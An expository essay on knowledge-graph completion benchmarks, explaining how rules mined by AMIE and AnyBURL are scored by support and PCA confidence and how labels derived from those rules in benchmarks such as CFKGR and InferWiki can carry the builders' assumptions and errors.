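# Benchmarks built from mined rules: how rule-derived labels can carry the evaluator's assumptions

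## Knowledge graphs, mined rules and the labels made from them

Some machine reasoning benchmarks take their questions, and often their answers, from if-then rules that a program has found in a database of facts. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare systems that fill gaps in databases and, more recently, language models that answer questions using a database. Each item has a label, the answer that counts as correct. When the label comes from a rule, a statement counts as correct because the rule implies it.

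### Triples and missing facts

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, describe it as a drawing with a node for each entity and a labelled arrow for each relation between two entities. Volunteers built two of the best-known graphs, Wikidata and Freebase, and most benchmarks in this field use one or the other.

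Large knowledge graphs are missing many facts. *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2013 count in which over 93% of the people in Freebase had no place of birth. Knowledge graph completion is the task of filling in such missing facts. A system either receives a query with a blank, such as (Marie Curie, place of birth, ?), and ranks the entities that might fill it, or receives a whole triple and classifies it as valid or not. Many of these systems are knowledge graph embeddings, models that represent every entity and relation as a vector and use the vectors to compute how plausible a triple is.

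To score such a system, an evaluator has to decide what a missing triple means. Under the closed-world assumption, every fact absent from the graph is false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, use a toy graph in which Marie Curie's only citizenship is Polish. When the question is whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no", which is correct, and the open-world answer is "unknown". But the graph also lacks her French citizenship, so the closed-world answer to whether she was French is "no", which is wrong. The open-world assumption avoids this mistake, but under it no question can be answered "no". Hogan and colleagues mention a compromise in which the owner of a graph declares part of it complete and treats only that part as closed.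 A tourist board could do this for flights, for example, if it were certain that its graph included all of them.

Treating missing facts as false can lower a model's score. In *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025) trained four embedding models on a random tenth of each of two large Freebase datasets. They scored each model twice, first treating every fact outside the tenth as false, then no longer penalizing predictions that appeared in the full dataset. Mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the right answer, was 4 to 7 percent higher the second time. The real penalty for correct predictions is probably larger, because the full datasets are also far from complete. It can't be measured exactly, since that would require a complete graph, and the researchers note that such a graph would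 not need completion models.

### Rules

A rule is an if-then pattern over relations. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) gives this one:

marriedTo(X, Y) ∧ livesIn(X, Z) ⇒ livesIn(Y, Z)

An example of a rule is "if X is married to Y and X lives in Z, then Y lives in Z." The "if" part is the body of the rule and the "then" part is the head. If we replace the letters with real people and a real town, and the graph contains the triples in the body, the head gives a triple that the graph may or may not contain.

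Rule mining is the automatic search for rules that hold often in a knowledge graph. A mining program such as AMIE or AnyBURL generates candidate rules, counts how often each one holds in the graph, and keeps those whose counts pass some threshold.

Researchers don't treat the rules a miner keeps as laws. Hogan and colleagues give the example of a miner that finds that most flight routes run in both directions and produces the rule that a flight from X to Y implies a flight from Y to X. They note that such rules need not hold in every case. Some mined rules do hold without exception because of what the words mean, such as Liu and colleagues' example that a mother's mother is a grandmother. The rule about spouses describes a common pattern, and many couples don't fit it. A miner can tell the two kinds of rule apart only by counting cases, and in an incomplete graph even the grandmother rule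 will appear to have exceptions.

### Why evaluators turned to rules

A completion benchmark usually sets aside a random share of a graph's triples for testing and leaves the rest for training. FB15k-237 and WN18RR, the two standard datasets of this type, were still widely used when *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025) surveyed the field. Liu and colleagues grant that a random split is a sound test of whether a model has learned how triples are distributed in a graph, but they object that it gives little information about whether the model can infer one fact from others.

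Cao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Are Missing Links Predictable?*, show why with two test items from FB15k-237. The first asks for the location of a person named David, and the answer is Florida. The related training triples give only his birthplace, Atlanta, and his nationality, American, from which no person could infer Florida. A model might still rank Florida near the top because many Americans in the graph live there, but that would be a guess based on Americans in general. The second item asks for a month in which people travel to Zurich, and the answer is October. The training data already list the other eleven months, so a correct answer shows nothing useful about the system.

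Graphs often store one fact twice, once in each direction, and a random split can put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that a model that has seen a film's "directed by" triple then only needs to reverse it to produce the "director of" triple. Leaks like this inflated scores on the predecessors of FB15k-237 and WN18RR, which is why the newer versions exist. The newer versions may not be better in every way, though, because "If X directed by Y, then Y director of X" is a rule like any other. Cao and colleagues argue that learning such patterns is also part of inference, provided that they do not crowd out other patterns.

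Cao and colleagues applied their mined rules to CoDEx-M, a Wikidata dataset with a random split. Given the training data, the rules could derive about a third of the true triples held out for validation and testing (7,050 of 20,622). Models may still be able to predict some of the rest, because the figure depends on which rules the miner found, and an embedding can pick up evidence too diffuse for any short rule. But when a model fails on one of those remaining triples, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model reasoned badly or the training data contained no evidence for the triple.

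Rules remove that doubt. If the triples in a rule's body stay in the training data and the head becomes the test item, the training data contains evidence for every test item. Cao and colleagues built their benchmark, InferWiki, on this principle.

Researchers have since applied the argument to language models. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study systems in which a language model looks up facts in a knowledge graph before it answers. Earlier researchers had tested how such systems cope with gaps by deleting triples at random or along the shortest path to the answer, which can leave a question with no route to its answer. Zhou and colleagues delete only triples that a mined rule can restore. For example, when the question is who Justin Bieber's brother is, they delete the triple that names Jaxon Bieber but keep the triples that make Jeremy Bieber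 the father of both. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) reports results on the resulting benchmark, BRINK.

### One item, two labels

Suppose that Paris were in Japan. Japan is part of Asia. Is it then plausible that Paris is in Asia?

Zellinger, Stephan and Roth (2024) put this question in the instructions for the people who checked CFKGR, their benchmark in *Counterfactual Reasoning with Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. The benchmark adds a false triple to a graph and tests whether a system can work out what else would change. A rule supplies the consequence: if X is in country Y, and Y is on continent Z, then X is on continent Z. "Paris is in Asia" is the conclusion of that rule, so the question tests inference.

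The procedure that builds the benchmark assigns this item an expected label, "likely", before any person has looked at it. Several people then read the supposition about Japan, the fact about Asia and the statement about Paris, and choose "likely", "unlikely" or "unsure". The majority choice is the human label. Collecting human labels for items that already have an expected label is called re-annotation. For the Paris item the two labels agree, and the instructions present "likely" as the right choice.

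The same rule can also serve to pick items out of a test set that already exists. Imagine an ordinary test set with the triple (Lyon, continent, Europe) in it. If the training data place Lyon in France and France in Europe, the rule derives the triple and it stays; triples that no rule derives go. What remains is a filtered test set. Its labels still come from the graph, and the rules affect only which items count. (Papers on completion also speak of a "filtered setting" for ranking scores, in which the evaluator strikes other known right answers from a ranking before reading off the position of the one under test. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

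### What a label stands for

A mined rule records a regularity in a database, but people who read a benchmark score take the labels behind it to be facts about the world or what good reasoning would conclude. Treating a regularity as either requires an argument, and copying the rule's conclusion into the answer key does not provide one.

In rule mining, "true" means "in the graph". *MPRM* (2025), which presents a rule miner, defines the statements in a rule as true or false according to the knowledge graph. *CLARK* (2026), more careful than most, treats the confidence of a mined rule (roughly the share of its predictions found in the graph) as a measure of reliability on the observed data, and explicitly not as a probability about the open world. A benchmark that labels every conclusion of a rule "yes" assumes much more than that measure supports.

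The "yes" could stand for three different things, and a rule can be right about one and wrong about another.

One way to judge a rule's conclusion is by whether it is true. Razniewski and colleagues define truth using an ideal knowledge base that contains every true statement about a domain, of which the stored graph is only a part. They admit that the ideal is unclear for some relations, such as hobbies. Einstein played the violin, but it is hard to say whether going for a walk was also a hobby of his. The ideal is clear enough for continents, and the rule from the Paris example sometimes gets the continent wrong. Cayenne, the capital of French Guiana, is in France, and France is in Europe, but Cayenne is in South America.

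A conclusion follows from the given facts if it cannot be false when they are true. Cao and colleagues illustrate rule mining with the rule that if X is married to Y and X is the father of Z, then Y is the mother of Z. LeBron James is married to Savannah Brinson and is the father of Bronny James, so by this rule she is Bronny's mother. That is true, but it does not follow from those two facts, because a man's wife may be his child's stepmother. It follows only if we also accept the rule as a premise, and whether to accept the rule was the point at issue. David's item has the same problem, although it involves no rule. The graph gives his location as Florida, but his birthplace and nationality do not imply that.

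The last is what people would conclude. Researchers on textual entailment, the task of judging whether one passage supports another, chose this target deliberately. In the definition quoted in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), a text entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This includes very probable conclusions and ones that rely on common knowledge, such as that the president of a country is a citizen of it. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) likewise describes labels meant to reflect what readers assume from their knowledge of the world as well as what logic requires. The conclusion about Bronny's mother would probably meet this standard. But the standard has its own weakness, because people disagree. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural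 Language Inference* (2022) traces some of the disagreement to conclusions that are merely probable and some to sentences that annotators read in more than one way, and a majority vote hides both.

"Paris is in Asia" is false, but it follows from the supposition and the fact about Japan once the rule is granted, and nearly anyone would conclude it. So the expected label in CFKGR cannot represent truth about the actual world, and it is not presented that way. The stated link between the benchmark's rules and plausible reasoning is the "logic-world assumption" that plausible changes to a graph mostly follow regularities that rules can express, even though the available rules are incomplete and not always right.

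Paris is an easy case for that assumption. Zellinger and colleagues mention a harder one. If Meg White (the drummer of the White Stripes) were a member of Girls Aloud, would her bandmate Jack White be in Girls Aloud too? A person may hesitate because Girls Aloud is a girl group, and the three researchers ask whether the judgement would change for some other band. It well might, but a rule that infers one associate's band membership from another's gives "likely" for every band.

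### The case for labels from rules

Rule-derived labels are still useful, partly because they take little human work to produce. Zellinger and colleagues generated 19,584 test facts from 26 rules for the middle-sized version of CFKGR, while labeling 1,530 instances by hand took twelve volunteers, including the researchers, with four to six people judging each instance. Zhou and colleagues got 34,651 questions from 235 rules on their largest graph. Anyone with the same graph, rules and random seed can also reproduce the same labels, which a panel of annotators can't guarantee, and annotator fatigue can't cause two items with the same pattern to get different labels.

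More important for research, a rule identifies the inference that an item calls for, so Cao and colleagues could break their results down by type of rule. TransE, an early embedding, represents a relation as a fixed shift from one vector to another. It cannot properly represent a symmetric relation such as "sibling", because the same shift would have to lead from A to B and from B back to A, and only a shift of zero does that. TransE ranked the right answer first on 0% of symmetric items, against 48% of items where one relation implies a broader one. This limitation explains TransE's 0%, but not why RotatE, an embedding that can represent symmetry, managed only 19% on the same items. For a finding like this, it hardly matters whether the rules are true of the world, because the test was whether a model had learned a pattern present in its training data, and the rule is the right standard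 for that.

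## Choosing rules by support and confidence

The rules in CFKGR came from AMIE, while Cao and colleagues applied rules from AnyBURL to CoDEx-M. The two programs search for rules in opposite directions, and which rules they keep depends on the assumptions built into them about facts missing from the graph.

### AMIE: starting from a conclusion

AMIE starts with a conclusion and adds conditions to it. Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues (2013), in *AMIE*, introduced the program, and Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining*, use the relation "speaks" to show how it works:

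1. AMIE begins with an empty body. The rule is just "X speaks Y", which applies to every person and every language.
2. It adds a condition with a new variable, such as "Y is the official language of Z". The rule is not usable yet, because nothing connects Z to X.
3. It adds a condition that connects variables already in the rule, such as "X is a national of Z". The rule is now "if X is a national of Z, and Y is the official language of Z, then X speaks Y".
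4. It counts how often the rule holds in the graph. AMIE outputs the rule if it passes the thresholds and has a higher confidence than the shorter rule it grew from.

AMIE does this for every relation and every possible condition, which would take far too long without limits. It drops a rule once it accounts for less than 1% of the known facts of the relation in its head. This doesn't lose any rule that meets the 1% minimum, because adding a condition never increases the number of facts a rule accounts for. By default, AMIE also limits rules to three statements (two conditions and a conclusion) and requires a confidence of at least 10%. *Rule2Text* (2025), a project on explaining mined rules in plain language, used AMIE 3.5.1 with the same length limit and confidence threshold, but raised the 1% minimum to 10%. Within such limits the search is complete, so two runs on the same graph give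 the same rules.

### AnyBURL: starting from a single case

AnyBURL starts with one fact and generalizes from what surrounds it. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. AnyBURL picks a fact, such as that Ed speaks Dutch, and takes a random walk through the graph from there. One walk finds that Ed lives in the Netherlands and that Dutch is the language of the Netherlands.
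2. It writes the walk down as a rule without variables: Ed speaks Dutch if Ed lives in the Netherlands and the Netherlands has Dutch as its language. This rule cannot predict anything new.
3. It replaces some or all of the names with variables. The most general version is "X speaks Y if X lives in A and A has the language Y". AnyBURL also produces narrower versions that keep a name, such as "X speaks Dutch if X lives in a place where the language is Dutch".
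4. It estimates the confidence of each version and stores the ones that pass a threshold.

The loop continues until it reaches a time limit. Another walk might go from Ed to his spouse Lisa and then to her birthplace, which gives the rule that a person speaks Dutch if they are married to someone born in that town.

In the fourth step, AnyBURL samples at most 1,000 cases by default, because an exact count is slow on a large graph. *MPRM* criticizes this sampling for giving up accuracy for speed, and replaces it with an estimate based on a Markov chain, a model of random steps from one state to the next.

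AnyBURL produces far more rules than AMIE because it keeps rules about particular entities. In *Discovering the unknown* (2024), Kouagou, Yilmaz and colleagues ran AnyBURL for 500 seconds on FB15k-237 and got 1,414,568 rules, while AMIE+, a faster version of AMIE, found 7,591. They also note that AnyBURL gives different rules on each run. Anyone who builds a benchmark with AnyBURL therefore has to publish the rules, because the graph and the program aren't enough to recover them.

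### Support and two kinds of confidence

A rule makes a prediction whenever the graph contains facts that match its body. Both programs count each pair of subject and object once, even if the rule reaches it by several routes. Galárraga and colleagues chose this method because an irrelevant condition could raise the count if every route counted. For example, if we added "X has a friend W" to a rule, each pair would count once for every friend X has.

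Three quantities follow from the count:

- Support = the number of predictions that are in the graph.
- Standard confidence = support ÷ all predictions.
- PCA confidence = support ÷ the predictions whose subject has at least one known value for the relation.

The partial completeness assumption (PCA) is that if the graph lists one value of a relation for a subject, it lists all of them.

Suppose the earlier rule about spouses (if X is married to Y and X lives in Z, then Y lives in Z) makes 100 predictions in some graph.

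| What the graph lists for Y | Predictions | Standard confidence | PCA confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y lives in Z | 40 | right | right |
| Y lives somewhere else, and no other home | 30 | wrong | wrong |
| No home at all | 30 | wrong | left out |
| Result | 100 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 40/70 = 0.57 |

Standard confidence uses the closed-world assumption, which treats all 60 missing predictions as wrong. If the facts in the graph are true, at least 40 of the 100 predictions are right. Standard confidence can therefore be too low but not too high, and it is lowest for rules with the largest share of predictions not yet in the graph.

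PCA confidence can be too high or too low. Suppose that the 30 people with a different known home have no second one. The true share of correct predictions is then 0.70 if everyone without a listed home lives with their spouse, and 0.40 if none of them do. The PCA confidence of 0.57 is accurate only if people without a listed home live with their spouse as often as people with one. They may not, because editors of a graph tend to record more about famous people, who may also be more likely to own a home apart from their spouse.

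The assumption about known values can fail too. Ławrynowicz and colleagues explain it as a guess that an editor who enters one value for a subject probably enters the rest in the same batch. They find this sensible for birthplace and nationality, where most people have one value, but less so for friendships or co-authors. It can also fail for languages. Their example graph lists only French for Emmanuel Macron, so when a rule that people who work for the EU speak English correctly predicts that he speaks it, PCA confidence counts the prediction as an error. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* treats the PCA as one test of whether a list of values is complete, and says other tests should work better in some cases.

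Galárraga and colleagues compared standard confidence with PCA confidence on YAGO2, a graph with about 948,000 facts. They checked the predictions that were not in YAGO2 against a later version of the graph and, for a sample, against Wikipedia. The ten rules with the highest PCA confidence made 135,000 new predictions, of which 39% were right. The thirty rules with the highest standard confidence made only 113,000, of which 32% were right. PCA confidence was better at finding productive rules, but most of the new predictions were still wrong.

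They also measured how far each confidence score was from a rule's actual precision on new facts. For the twenty most precise rules, the average gap was 0.32 for PCA confidence and 0.76 for standard confidence. Over all rules the gaps were 0.29 and 0.33, so the advantage of PCA confidence came mostly from the most precise rules. A gap of 0.29 is large for anyone using the score to justify a label. A rule with a PCA confidence of 0.57 could easily be right about new facts a quarter of the time, or most of the time.

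### The scores of CFKGR's rules

CFKGR's rules come from an earlier benchmark, *CoDEx* (2020). Safavi and Koutra, who built *CoDEx*, ran AMIE3 on its three Wikidata graphs and published the resulting rules. Zellinger and colleagues list the scores of ten rules for the middle-sized graph, and the table below shows seven. Wikidata gives every relation a property number, such as P112 for "founded by".

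| If | then | Properties | Support | PCA confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y founded X, and Y is a citizen of Z | the country of X is Z | P112, P27 → P17 | 38 | 0.826 |
| X died in Y, and Z is the official language of Y | X speaks Z | P20, P37 → P1412 | 836 | 0.818 |
| X is married to Y, and Y is a citizen of Z | X is a citizen of Z | P26, P27 → P27 | 682 | 0.661 |
| X is a citizen of Y, and Z is the official language of Y | X speaks Z | P27, P37 → P1412 | 9,937 | 0.543 |
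| X is in country Y, and Y is on continent Z | X is on continent Z | P17, P30 → P30 | 100 | 0.427 |
| X is in administrative area Y, and Y is in country Z | X is in country Z | P131, P17 → P17 | 82 | 0.297 |
| Y is in the cast of film X, and Y died in Z | X takes place in Z | P161, P20 → P840 | 87 | 0.134 |

The order has little to do with how good a reason each rule gives for its conclusion. Hardly anyone would dispute that a town in Bavaria is in Germany because Bavaria is, but the rule behind this inference scores only 0.297. The rule about founders scores 0.826, the highest in the table. It relies on people usually starting organizations in their own country, which is useful evidence but can easily mislead, since emigrants start organizations too.

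Multiple values are a likely cause of the low scores for the two geographical rules. If a graph places Russia in both Europe and Asia, the continent rule makes two predictions for every Russian city, and one of them is usually wrong. A region might also list both a present and a former state as its country, while a town in the region lists only the present one, so the prediction with the former state counts as an error. The rule about citizens and official languages has the same difficulty with a country like Switzerland, which has four national languages. It also concerns languages, where the PCA is weak.

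Some of the scores also come from very few cases. Dividing support by PCA confidence gives the number of predictions used to compute a score, which is 46 for the founder rule and about 18,300 for the rule about citizens and languages. Eight of the founder rule's predictions counted as wrong, and two more errors would have lowered its confidence below 0.8. The same rule has a confidence of 0.709 (presumably also PCA confidence) on the largest CoDEx graph, so the score depends on the graph as well as the rule.

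The film rule correctly ranks last, because where an actor dies has no effect on where a film takes place, and the death usually comes years later. The rule is still right more often than one might expect, since many film actors die in Los Angeles or New York and many films take place there. Its score of 0.134 was above AMIE's default threshold of 10%, so it stayed in the set.

A rule with a low score can still have a good reason behind it. Kouagou and colleagues mined a graph of drugs and diseases and found the rule that if two compounds resemble each other, they treat the same disease. Its PCA confidence was 0.11, slightly below that of the film rule. Scores from different graphs aren't strictly comparable, but a pharmacologist would take the drug rule seriously as a lead, whereas nobody would use actors' death records to work out where a film is set.

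### What mining builds in

Gaps in the graph lower the scores of sound rules, as with the grandmother rule, and so affect which rules are selected. A benchmark that keeps only high-scoring rules will mostly test the relations that editors recorded carefully.

Common entities also have a large influence, because the formulas give each prediction equal weight. A country with thousands of citizens in the graph therefore counts for more than a country with ten. In *FactNet* (2026), a large multilingual graph, the top 1% of nodes each have more than about 1,200 outgoing links in the rule-derived part of the graph, and the maximum is about 280,000. Most of these nodes are countries, occupations and other broad categories.

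Sampling can make this worse. Betz and colleagues report that an earlier version of AnyBURL followed one path deep into the graph before trying others. If the path reached the United States, most of the sampled cases might pass through that node, and the program would estimate the confidence of a rule about the United States instead of the general rule. The current version picks a new random starting point for each case.

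A rule can also score well when its condition is irrelevant. *Graph Pattern-based Association Rules Evaluated Under No-repeated-anything Semantics* (2025) proves that when a rule's body and head are statistically independent, its confidence equals the head's base rate, which is how often the head holds regardless of the body. In an example with made-up numbers from Betz and colleagues, the rule "X speaks English if X lives somewhere" has a confidence of 0.62. AnyBURL also mines rules with no conditions, and "X speaks English" on its own has a confidence of 0.623. The condition adds nothing, but a confidence threshold of 0.6 would keep the rule.

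One remedy is lift, which is confidence divided by the base rate. A lift of 1 means the condition makes no difference. *RAHC* (2026), a system for completing a graph of materials synthesis, uses lift alongside support and confidence. It also checks each rule's statistical significance, its stability when the data are resampled, and its rate of counterexamples. These checks would flag the rule about living somewhere and show how little data supports the founder rule.

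Filtering by lift might not remove the film rule. A film picked at random is almost never set in a city picked at random, so the rule's confidence would be high compared with this base rate. A fairer test would be to give each film the cast of another film and recalculate the confidence. If it stayed near 0.134, the rule would reflect only that Los Angeles and New York are common both as settings and as places of death.

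The rules that AMIE and AnyBURL mine cannot conclude that something is false. If Paris were in Japan, it would no longer be in France, but no rule of this form can express that. Zellinger and colleagues give this as a reason why CFKGR covers only the facts that a supposition would add, not those it would make false. Ławrynowicz and colleagues describe RuDiK, a miner that finds negative rules. It needs false statements to learn from, and it generates them using the same assumption as PCA confidence, that if the graph lists any value for a subject, the unlisted values are false. The missing statement that Macron speaks English could therefore become one of its false examples.

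### What a benchmark builder can do

The easiest way to choose rules is to set a minimum confidence. Both kinds of confidence are still standard measures in new work on mining, such as *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026), but researchers have not agreed on a cut-off. *Probabilistic Circuits for Knowledge Graph Completion with Reduced Rule Sets* (2025) uses a minimum of 50% for the smallest CoDEx graph, 60% for FB15k-237, 70% for a graph about nations, and no minimum for three other datasets.

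A threshold of 0.5 would remove the film rule and both geographical rules from the CFKGR table but keep the founder rule. A threshold of 0.2 would remove only the film rule, which is better, but we can only tell that by reading the rules. Zellinger and colleagues used no threshold of their own, and they acknowledge that some of their rules are probably not valid for reasoning about suppositions. The problem is likely to be worse on larger graphs. AMIE3 found 26, 44 and 93 rules on the three CoDEx graphs, from smallest to largest, and their average confidence fell from 0.630 to 0.556 to 0.459.

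A single cut-off can also fill a benchmark with rules about a few common relations. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (Eiter, Soldà and Xia, 2026), which studies how to shrink AnyBURL's rule sets, tries a quota for each relation. It divides the rules among relations as some parliaments divide seats among parties, using each relation's frequency in the validation data in place of votes. Each relation then keeps its rules with the most support. A benchmark builder could do the same to cover more relations, but would have to accept weaker rules for some of them.

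Limiting the length of rules is another simple filter. Shorter rules are more reliable, but they also produce easier questions. An audit in *FactNet* checked whether links derived by rules followed from the facts behind them. It found that 95.3% of direct links did, compared with 91.8% of links with one intermediate step and 88.2% of links with two.

Running a second miner takes some computing time and requires matching two sets of rules. If AMIE and AnyBURL both find a rule, it is probably not an artifact of one program's search method. But both count cases in the same graph, so its gaps and common entities affect both. The film rule is a simple chain of two relations that either program could find, so their agreement would not be evidence for it. AnyBURL's scores may also differ from AMIE's for the same rule, because AnyBURL estimates them from samples and requires different variables to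 stand for different entities.

A more ambitious option is to fill some of the gaps in the graph and mine again. Kouagou and colleagues trained embeddings on seven graphs, added the missing triples that the embeddings scored highest, and ran AMIE+ on the expanded graphs. Adding 50 triples from TransE to FB15k-237 eliminated 2,449 of the original 7,591 rules and produced 467 new ones. The lost rules had an average PCA confidence of 0.51, compared with 0.59 for the rules that stayed, and the researchers conclude that the method removes poor rules.

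That conclusion is doubtful. FB15k-237 has hundreds of thousands of triples, and 50 more could hardly cause the loss of a third of the rules. When the researchers added 5,000 triples instead, the number of lost rules barely changed, from 2,449 to 2,512. It seems more likely that the runs before and after the addition differed in some other way, such as the portion of the graph that AMIE+ received.

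*On the Effectiveness of Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2022) used the test differently, extending WN18RR in 48 ways and counting how often AMIE3 found each original rule again. The paper reports a strong correlation between a rule's PCA confidence and this count, with some exceptions. For example, a rule with a confidence of 0.887 was found 24 times, while one with 0.727 was found 34 times. Finding a rule in many versions of a graph is some evidence that it is robust. But if the added triples come from an embedding, the rules partly reflect what that embedding has learned, and a benchmark made from those rules would favor similar models.

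The remaining option is to read the rules. Eiter and colleagues point out that no expert could review the millions of rules some miners produce, but AMIE3 found only 44 on the middle-sized CoDEx graph. One person could read those in an hour and would surely question the film rule. For a set of this size, setting a low threshold and then reading the rules seems better than relying on a high threshold alone, because a reader can keep the rule about administrative areas despite its low score. The drawback is that the benchmark then also reflects the reader's idea of a good inference. Two readers might disagree about the founder rule, so builders who select by hand should publish the rules they rejected as well as those they kept.

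## Turning rules into test items and expected labels

To turn rules into test items, a program applies each rule to the graph and collects the conclusions. The builder of the benchmark then has to label them, and a rule can affect the label in one of three ways:

- Selecting: the graph already contains the conclusion. The label "true" comes from the graph, and the rule only decides that this fact becomes a test item.
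- Asserting: the graph does not contain the conclusion. The builder labels it "true" because the rule implies it.
- Stipulating: the builder creates an artificial world in which the rule holds by definition, so its conclusions are true there.

The continent rule, which puts a place on the same continent as its country, can do all three. Suppose a graph lists France as the country of both Lyon and Cayenne, and Europe as the continent of Lyon, but lists no continent for Cayenne. The rule selects the true fact that Lyon is in Europe. It also produces the false conclusion that Cayenne, which is in South America, is in Europe. If a builder instead invents a planet with its own towns and continents and declares that the rule holds there, every conclusion drawn from the rule is true on that planet. However, a system can get them all right without knowing any geography.

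### Selecting facts that are already in the graph

Cao and colleagues used rules mostly in this way when they built InferWiki. They extracted two graphs from a September 2019 copy of Wikidata. They used the large graph, which has 8.6 million triples about the 800,000 most frequent entities, only to mine rules. They took the training and test data from the small graph, which has 1.28 million triples about the 120,000 most frequent entities.

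Using a single graph for both purposes would have given an advantage to any system that mines rules, because it could find the same rules again. A rule that is common in the large graph may be rare in the small one, and so harder to find. The separation is only partial, though, because the small graph is part of the large one.

AnyBURL ran on the large graph for 500 seconds and found 251,317 rules, of which Cao and colleagues kept the 168,996 with a confidence above 0.1. Their program then searched the small graph for places where all the premises in a rule's body hold. It put the premise triples into the training set and the conclusion into the test set. In the LeBron James example, the triples about his marriage and his son Bronny go into the training set, and the triple that Savannah Brinson is Bronny's mother goes into the test set.

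Conclusions that were already in Wikidata automatically received a positive label. Annotators labeled the other 4,053 by hand. The larger version of the benchmark, InferWiki64k, has 15,494 positive items for validation and testing. Even if the annotators had judged all 4,053 conclusions to be true, 74% of the positive items would still be facts already in Wikidata, which the rules only selected.

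The label of a selected fact is as reliable as the graph, but a threshold as low as 0.1 can skew the choice of items. A rule just above that threshold makes about nine predictions that the graph does not confirm for every one that it does. When such a rule derives a triple that happens to be in Wikidata, the triple is true, but the rule's premises are poor evidence for it. A rule as weak as CFKGR's film rule, which has a PCA confidence of 0.134, could pass. An item could then require inferring where a film takes place solely from where one of its actors died. That is hardly better than inferring David's location from his birthplace and nationality, the kind of item InferWiki was supposed to replace.

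The rules also determine which relations and patterns appear in the test, and how often. Cao and colleagues counted the test triples by relation, by pattern and by number of steps, then removed triples at random from the most frequent groups until the people checking the result found the balance acceptable. This stops a few common patterns from dominating the benchmark, but the average score then reflects a mix the researchers chose. Short paths still contain more rare relations and long paths more common ones, so a difference in score between short and long items could come from either the length or the relations.

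The way a benchmark is built can also leave patterns in its training graph. In *A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion* (2026), presented on a University of Mannheim page, Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues examine benchmarks that test systems on entities absent from the training data. They found that the usual way of making these benchmarks from older datasets introduces systematic biases into the graph's structure that a model can exploit. InferWiki is a different type of benchmark, but its training graph is also unusual because it contains many complete rule bodies whose conclusions the program has moved to the test set.

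Cao and colleagues made some items harder by replacing a premise with other triples that imply it. For example, instead of the triple that LeBron is Bronny's father, the training set might contain the triples that LeBron is Bryce's father and that Bronny is Bryce's brother. A system would then have to work out the missing premise first. These replacements raised the maximum number of steps from 4 to 9 and the average from 1.5 to 2.9.

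The confidence of an extended path is the product of the confidences of its rules, so a path that uses two rules with a confidence of 0.7 each has a confidence of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This is the probability that both steps are right if each rule is right 70% of the time and the rules' errors are independent. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from 0.4, if the rules never fail together, to 0.7, if they always do. Independence is doubtful in the James example because the rule that brothers have the same father and the rule that a father's wife is the mother both tend to fail in families with children from earlier relationships. They would often fail together, so 0.49 would be too low.

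Cao and colleagues used this product to make InferWiki16k, a smaller and denser version that leaves out positive items with confidence below 0.6. A path with two rules at 0.7 has a confidence of 0.49, so it is removed. A path with three equally reliable rules stays only if each has a confidence of at least about 0.84. The cutoff therefore removes long chains of fairly good rules as well as weak rules. ConvE, an embedding model that uses a convolutional neural network, ranked the right answer first on 68% of queries in InferWiki16k and 48% in InferWiki64k. Cao and colleagues attribute such differences to the denser graph and the more reliable rules, but the loss of long chains may also have contributed.

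### Asserting facts that the graph lacks

When a rule is used to infer a fact, the resulting label can be false. InferWiki's sample rule makes a father's spouse the mother of his child. Suppose Tom has a daughter, Ana, from his marriage to Rosa, and later marries Julia. If the graph lists both marriages, the rule implies that Rosa and Julia are each Ana's mother. Wikidata may well contain the first conclusion, which would then become a positive item. It would not contain the second, and a builder who labeled it "true" because of the rule would be wrong. If Tom's second marriage were to a man, the rule would imply that this man was Ana's mother.

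InferWiki avoids many of these errors because annotators check the conclusions that are missing from Wikidata. They may consult any source, including Wikipedia and specialist websites. One published item shows why these checks are needed. In the training data, Mary and Carl both belong to the Republican Party, and Carl works in London. Mary is also an actor and has a spouse. Given these facts, the rules imply that Mary works in London, but InferWiki labels this conclusion "unknown". The hand labels also contain errors. In a check of 300 test items, annotators agreed with InferWiki's labels 84.3% of the time.

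CFKGR has no such check before it assigns a label. Zellinger and colleagues used only rules that join two relations into a third, such as the continent rule. For each rule, their program makes test items as follows:

1. It picks two triples from the training data, one for each condition of the rule, that do not connect. For the continent rule, these could be "Paris is in France" and "Japan is in Asia".
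2. It alters one of them so that they connect. "Paris is in Japan" becomes the supposition, and "Japan is in Asia" is the context.
3. It applies the rule, which gives "Paris is in Asia", and labels this conclusion "true". It only uses cases where neither the supposition nor the conclusion is in the original graph.
4. It adds two "near" facts, which involve an entity from the supposition, and one "far" fact from elsewhere in the graph. It labels all three "true" because it assumes that the supposition leaves them unchanged.
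5. It makes three negative examples from each of these four facts by replacing one part at a time.

Each supposition therefore produces 16 items, and the 19,584 test items for the middle-sized graph come from 1,224 suppositions. Only one item in sixteen has a label that comes from a rule, and these items test whether a system can work out the consequences of a supposition. The near and far facts test whether it retains the facts it already had.

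The labels of the near facts can also be wrong. The program excludes only the context when choosing near facts, so it could pick "Paris is in France", which involves an entity from the supposition, and label it "true" in a world where Paris is in Japan. This error comes from not accounting for the facts that a supposition would make false.

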